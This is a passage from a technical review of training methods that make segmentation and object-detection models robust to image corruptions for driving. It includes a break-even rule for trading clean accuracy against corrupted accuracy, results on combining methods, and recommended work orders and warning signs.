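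The method uses this in the first five epochs of training. It compares the first-stage filters from each epoch and keeps the set whose outputs change least under corruption, with some preference for later epochs. It then replaces the less stable half of that set with altered copies of the stable half, made by shuffling each filter's input channels and flipping or transposing the filter. A filter for one diagonal edge can become a filter for its mirror image. Training then continues as usual.

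| Model | Test set | Clean, without / with | Corrupted, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes | 78.6 / 77.9 | 36.2 / 39.2 |
| Mask2Former | Cityscapes | 79.3 / 77.3 | 40.8 / 47.1 |
| Mask2Former | ADE20K | 47.2 / 46.4 | 25.2 / 29.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 37.6 / 37.2 | 17.5 / 18.2 |
| RetinaNet | COCO | 36.3 / 36.6 | 17.1 / 17.6 |
| YOLOv5s | COCO | 39.8 / 39.1 | 19.9 / 22.1 |
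| YOLOv8s | COCO | 46.1 / 45.0 | 25.5 / 27.0 |

Segmentation models gain several points under corruption. Two-stage detectors gain 0.7 points or less, and a second training run might not reproduce that gain. The paper reports a consistent drop on clean images.

Its results show that a method can score much higher on synthetic corruptions without improving in real weather. Mask2Former gains 6.3 points on Cityscapes-C but loses 0.2 on the fog, night, rain and snow scenes of ACDC. Of the six segmentation models tested on ACDC, four change by 0.3 points or less on average, while PSPNet gains 1.6 and GCNet gains 3.8. DeepLabV3+ drops from 13.3 to 11.0 at night.

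### Do these methods cost less clean accuracy?

There are good reasons to expect these methods to sacrifice less accuracy on clean images. Changing a feature channel's statistics does not move edges or require a decoder to redraw the image, and a small adversarial perturbation leaves even a distant pedestrian visible. Perturbing features may also act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. Det-AdvProp improved EfficientDet-D3's accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points with ImageNet pretraining and by 2.1 points without it, when overfitting is more likely.

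The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which random styles lowered clean AP by 6 points when applied to the images but did not lower it when applied to the features. The share of unaltered training examples may explain part of this difference, because normalization perturbation is off half of the time and clean AP falls when its probability is set too high. On Cityscapes, Michaelis and colleagues likewise lost 7.9 points when they replaced the original images with stylized ones, but only 0.1 when they added the stylized images to the originals.

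Comparisons on SegFormer suggest the opposite. PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and similar images, gives B1 78.4 mIoU on clean Cityscapes images and 61.1 on corrupted ones, while CWFA gives it 78.2 and 61.7. B0 scores 75.7 and 56.7 with PixMix, and 75.6 and 56.3 with CWFA. In that comparison CWFA lowers B0's clean accuracy by 0.7 points, but the paper's main results show a gain of 0.1 for the same model, so the paper doesn't settle how much clean accuracy CWFA loses.

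Some image augmentations also avoid reducing clean accuracy. Adding noise to patches raised the clean AP of a COCO detector by one point, and OA-Mix raised it by half a point on Cityscapes. Whether a method changes pixels or features seems to matter less than how strong the change is, whether objects remain recognizable and how many clean images remain in training. A fair test would apply the same random statistics to images and to features, keep the same share of clean images, and evaluate both on noise and fog.

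The saving in training time is better established. CWFA lengthened an epoch of SegFormer-B0 on Cityscapes from 443 to 452 seconds, while AugMix lengthened it to 654. Replacing unstable filters adds about 0.01% to the training time of the epochs in which it runs. By a rough count of passes through the network, Det-AdvProp takes about four times the usual computation per training step, because it computes gradients for two altered copies of every image before training on either.

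## Combining interventions and deciding whether the clean cost is worth paying

Many of these training methods give up some accuracy on clean images to gain more on corrupted ones. Whether a vehicle benefits overall depends on how often it drives in conditions that corrupt its images.

### The break-even share

Let $q$ be the share of driving in corrupted conditions, $L$ the points of AP or mIoU that a method loses on clean images, and $G$ the points it gains on corrupted ones (mPC). Averaged over all driving, the score changes by $qG - (1-q)L$. This is positive, and the method pays, when

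$$q > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The table applies the rule to pairs of scores from Michaelis and colleagues (added stylized copies), Lee and colleagues (AugMix and stylized images) and *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (PRIME).

| Training | Dataset | Change on clean images | Change on corrupted images | Pays when $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized copies added | Cityscapes | −0.1 | +5.0 | 2% |
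| Stylized copies added | COCO | −1.7 | +2.2 | 44% |
| AugMix | Cityscapes | −2.7 | +2.7 | 50% |
| Stylized images, as Lee and colleagues list them | Cityscapes | −5.9 | +1.8 | 77% |
| PRIME during fine-tuning | COCO | −5.0 | −3.5 | never |
| PRIME during fine-tuning | ADE20K | +0.3 | +2.0 | always |

The rows with thresholds of 2% and 77% may describe the same detector compared with two different baselines, so using a baseline taken from elsewhere can reverse the decision.

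Thresholds close to zero are also unreliable. A loss of 0.1 points is smaller than the usual variation between training runs, and if the true loss were 0.5 points, the threshold would rise from 2% to 9%. The COCO threshold is more stable, staying between 35% and 50% when either number changes by half a point.

### Limits of the rule

The rule treats AP as an average over images, which it isn't. Suppose a clear image contains one car, and the detector draws a correct box with confidence 0.9 and a false one with confidence 0.6. AP is 100 because the correct box ranks first. A foggy image also contains one car, which the detector finds with confidence 0.5, so AP is again 100. When the evaluation script pools the two images, the false box from the clear image ranks above the correct box from the foggy one, and AP drops to about 83. A developer can avoid this by building one test set with the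 expected share of corrupted images and computing a single score for each model. The same applies to mIoU, which pools pixels over the whole test set.

The benchmark's mix of corruptions also differs from the road's. Noise makes up a fifth of mPC, and elastic transform counts as much as fog. If the shares $q_c$ of individual conditions are known, the method pays when

$$\sum_c q_c G_c > (1-q)L$$

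where $G_c$ is the gain under condition $c$. This can change the answer a lot. In the results of Lee and colleagues, AugMix gains 8.2 points under frost, 1.4 in fog and 1.0 under motion blur. With its clean loss of 2.7 points, the break-even share is 25% for a car that meets only frost, 66% for fog and 73% for motion blur.

The severity of a corruption matters as much as its type. On Foggy Cityscapes, the detector that Michaelis and colleagues trained only on stylized images loses AP in thin and medium fog but gains 3.8 points in the thickest. It is therefore worth using only in a car that spends more than two-thirds of its time in the thickest fog. In BDD100K's real weather, the share of driving time above which adding stylized copies to the training data is worthwhile is 20% for rain and 14% for snow, compared with 2% calculated from Cityscapes-C. However, the AP changes used to calculate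 the rain and snow thresholds are small enough to be due to chance.

When a condition is rare, the rule rejects almost any method that measurably lowers clean accuracy. Fog appears in 0.2% of BDD100K's images, so a method that gains 4 points in fog can lose only 0.008 points in clear weather, far less than any test can detect. The case for training on fog therefore has to rest on how serious the errors are.

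Errors in fog may well do more harm than errors in sunshine. If one point of AP in corrupted conditions is worth $w$ points in clear ones, the threshold becomes $L/(L+wG)$. With $w = 5$, it falls from 44% to 13% for stylized copies on COCO, and from 50% to 17% for AugMix on Cityscapes. Choosing $w$ requires a judgement about safety that can't be derived from AP. It could even be below 1 for a car that slows down or hands over control in fog. AP also averages over classes and confidence levels, but a car runs at one confidence threshold, and missing a pedestrian matters far more than drawing a loose box around a parked van.

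### Gains overlap when methods are combined

Several experiments tested two methods separately and together, so we can check whether their gains add up. All gains in the table are in points over the same baseline.

| Methods | Source and test | Gain of each alone | Gain together | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment, AugMix | Mintun and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 11.5, 8.9 | 17.1 | 84% |
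| ANT3x3, stylized images | Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 11.2, 6.0 | 13.4 | 78% |
| Normalization perturbation, colour and blur edits | Fan and colleagues, Foggy Cityscapes | 22.0, 13.5 | 23.2 | 65% |
| Rendered rain, CycleGAN rain | Tremblay and colleagues, real rain | 3.4, 1.8 | 3.4 | 65% |
| TAP, ADL | Guo and colleagues, Cityscapes-C | 1.9, 2.1 | 2.4 | 60% |

In every row, the two methods together gain less than the sum of their separate gains. This makes sense when both methods vary the same property, as normalization perturbation and colour edits both vary tone. The rain result is the worst, because adding the translated images also lowered AP in clear weather.

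Because of this overlap, a developer should apply the break-even rule to each added step rather than to the whole combination. In the classifiers of Rusak and colleagues, stylization alone lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raises accuracy under corruption by 6.0, so its break-even threshold is 20%. Adding stylization to ANT3x3 lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises accuracy under corruption by 2.2, for a threshold of 48%. The two methods together have a threshold of 13% compared with ordinary training, so a developer who checked only the combination would miss that adding stylization is a poor tradeoff.

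Improving the network itself involves no such trade-off. Michaelis and colleagues found that Hybrid Task Cascade, which combines a stronger backbone, a better head and extra training data, beats the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN by 14.3 points on clean COCO images and 14.5 on corrupted ones, so it is the better choice at any $q$.

Augmentation often helps less when the backbone is already more robust. CWFA adds 8.9 points under corruption to SegFormer-B1 but 2.6 to the much larger B5. Hamscher and colleagues found that SegFormer-B1 leads DeepLabV3+ by 2 points of corrupted mIoU with ordinary training, but trails it by 0.6 when both train on stylized images at their best settings. Under phase noise, SegFormer's score drops less steeply at first, but the convolutional networks trained with 8 to 32 stylized cells end up keeping the largest share of their clean score. Det-AdvProp is an exception, adding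 0.8 points to the smallest EfficientDet and 2.7 to the second largest.

A better backbone doesn't necessarily make up for an unsuitable augmentation. Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned a Swin-T with PRIME, and it remained the best of their models on both clean and corrupted images. But PRIME lowered its clean AP on COCO, as it had with the ResNets.

An architecture can also keep its robustness advantage after augmentation. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) added random blur and noise to the training of three detectors for vehicles seen from drones, with five runs each, and all three improved. The detector that routes features to specialised sub-networks according to how reliable the input looks kept 97.1% of its clean AP, against 94.2% for one that routes by content alone and 92.0% for the baseline. The standard deviations were at most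 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

One experiment suggests that methods can even reinforce each other. Sayem removed three parts of a segmentation model for camouflaged objects one at a time: the corrupted training copies, a branch that processes spatial frequencies, and a pair of losses for uncertainty and consistency. The Dice score on corrupted images fell by 0.041, 0.018 and 0.013. These drops add up to 0.072, more than the full model's 0.056 advantage over a plain network. If the methods overlapped, the sum would be smaller than that advantage. The frequency branch helps mainly with blur and the losses with noise, so they may overlap little. But the differences are tiny, and the test used the same types of corruption as the training.

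This work leaves open the most useful combination for a driving detector, a frozen DINOv2 with augmentation. Li and colleagues trained Cauvis without synthetic images, so their results don't show what augmentation would add.

### Noise gains at the expense of blur

An average can rise while the scores for some corruptions fall. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues found that Painting-by-Numbers did better than ordinary training in 74% of cases across five backbones and 16 corruptions. With the Xception-71 backbone, it gains 15.4 points of mIoU under noise and 0.7 on clean images but loses 3.4 under blur. This reverses the break-even rule. If blur is the only corruption a car meets, the method raises average mIoU only if blur affects less than 17% of its driving.

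The searched augmentation policy that Lee and colleagues tested shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It gains at least 3 points each in fog, frost and brightness, loses 3.5 under JPEG compression and 2.1 under frosted-glass blur, and raises mPC by only 0.4 points. Their own method scores lower on zoom blur as it grows more complex, with 5.4 for OA-Mix and 4.8 for OA-DG, compared with 6.2 for AugMix, although OA-DG has the best average. AugMix may do better on zoom blur because it blends shifted copies of the whole image, which looks somewhat like zoom blur, while OA-Mix moves objects only within their boxes.

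Training on exactly the test noise can also reduce accuracy on other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues trained one classifier on Gaussian noise at a single strong level and another on the five levels that ImageNet-C uses. Their overall accuracy is almost equal, at 49.4% and 49.2%. The averages with and without noise imply that the classifier trained on the test levels is about 7 points better under noise and 1.9 points worse on the other 12 corruptions.

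By the same calculation, adding stylized images to ANT3x3 raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the 12 corruptions other than noise and lowered it by about 3 points on noise. The batches contained fewer noisy images (45% instead of 50%), which may explain part of the drop.

Ordinary adversarial training causes the largest losses in the same paper. It lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, and the drops are especially severe in fog and low contrast.

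### An order of work for a driving detector

The backbone should come first because it determines the detector's speed and affects how much each later step can help. The later steps barely affect speed, so their order depends on how much training compute they need and how much they risk lowering clean accuracy.

| Step | Cost in training | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the share of each condition from driving logs and train the baseline three times | Two extra runs | None |
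| 2. Choose the backbone: frozen DINOv2-Large with an adapter if it is fast enough, otherwise ConvNeXt, or a ResNet with robust weights | One run per candidate; downloaded robust weights add nothing | 2.8 to 6.3 images per second for DINOv2-Large with an adapter on an RTX 3090; none for robust ResNet weights |
| 3. Add stylized copies, PhysAug or OA-DG | About 8 minutes to stylize Cityscapes, with half as many passes afterwards; up to about double the computation for OA-DG | None for stylized copies and PhysAug; for OA-DG, under 0.1% more computation with Faster R-CNN and 2.8% with YOLOv3 |
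| 4. Fine-tune on rendered fog, then on rendered rain | A short run; physically simulated heavy rain takes about 125 seconds per image on one processor core | None |
| 5. Try Det-AdvProp | Roughly four times the computation per step | None |

The DINOv2 speeds come from *GIFT*, and the added computation at run time comes from Lee and colleagues. The doubling for OA-DG is a rough estimate.

After each step, the developer should recalculate $L$ and $G$ against the previous step. A step is worth keeping if its break-even share is below the car's own $q$ and its gain is larger than the spread between the baseline runs. The options in step 3 overlap, so it is better to test them separately than to combine them. Lee and colleagues found this overlap with training losses. After OA-Mix had added 5.4 points of mPC, two existing contrastive losses added only 0.1 and 0.2 points, and the team's own loss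 added 1.0.

Step 4 may add little after a good general augmentation, as the comparison by Gupta and colleagues suggests. But rendered rain helped more in tests by Tremblay and colleagues, so the step is worth trying for a car that often drives in rain.

### An order of work for a segmenter

Segmenters can use two very cheap methods. CWFA suits SegFormer, and Painting-by-Numbers suits convolutional networks with label masks.

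| Step | Cost in training | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the largest SegFormer that meets the required frame rate | Larger models take longer to train | 15.2 images per second for B0 and 2.5 for B5 on full-size Cityscapes images |
| 2. Add CWFA, or Painting-by-Numbers for a convolutional network | About 2% or 2.5% more time | None |
| 3. Add stylized images with 16 cells, half of them stylized | About 3.3 hours to prepare Cityscapes once | None |
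| 4. Fine-tune on rendered fog | Six passes over about 500 images in the experiment of Sakaridis and colleagues | None |
| 5. Try AugMix | About 48% more time per epoch for SegFormer-B0 | None |

In step 3, a transformer may do better with one or four cells. Step 2 needs more care when the dataset has varied scenes. With SegFormer-B3 on ADE20K, CWFA lost 0.8 points on clean images and gained 0.8 on corrupted ones, so it raises the average score only if more than half of the images are corrupted. On Cityscapes, CWFA doesn't lower the same model's clean score.

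If a dataset also labels individual objects, Painting-by-Numbers can give each car or person its own colour instead of one colour per class. Kamann and colleagues call the results promising, but their main tests use class colours because all their reference datasets have class labels.

If a vehicle's chip can run only a small convolutional network, another option is to add layers designed to make the network less sensitive to image style. *StyleLess layer* (2021) compares a ResNet-18 with these layers to a plain ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, and reports better robustness for a small increase in network size. The method needs no masks and does slightly better than Painting-by-Numbers under spatter and frosted-glass blur. Unlike the steps in the table, it adds some computation at run time.

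### Warning signs

Most failures show up in a breakdown by class, object size or corruption type before they affect the average.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rises but mPC falls | Clean accuracy fell by a larger proportion, often because the edits are too strong, as with PRIME on COCO | Compare the absolute scores, weaken the edits or keep more untouched images |
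| Rare classes fall while roads and cars hold steady | Stylization removed the colour or texture that identifies those classes | Score each class and stylize fewer images or cells |
| Small objects fall on clean images | Edits erase them, or their boxes no longer fit | Draw the labels on edited images and reduce the strength |
| Small, distant classes fall under blur | Blur removes their detail, which Kamann and Rother saw even without special training | Compare with the baseline's loss on the same classes before blaming the method |
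| Scores rise only on corruptions that resemble the training edits | The network has learned those edits and little else | Leave that group out of the average and test on dissimilar corruptions |
| Noise scores rise while blur or JPEG scores fall | The network relies more on outlines, which blur smears and compression distorts | Weight each corruption by how often the camera meets it |
| Robustness from pretraining disappears after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning overwrote the robust weights | Compare with a frozen backbone, then try a lower learning rate and more passes |
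| mPC rises but scores in real weather don't | The synthetic corruptions don't resemble the weather on the road | Choose between methods by their scores on real images |
| The break-even share is close to 0% | The clean loss is within the variation between runs, or the baseline comes from another paper | Retrain the baseline several times in the same codebase |
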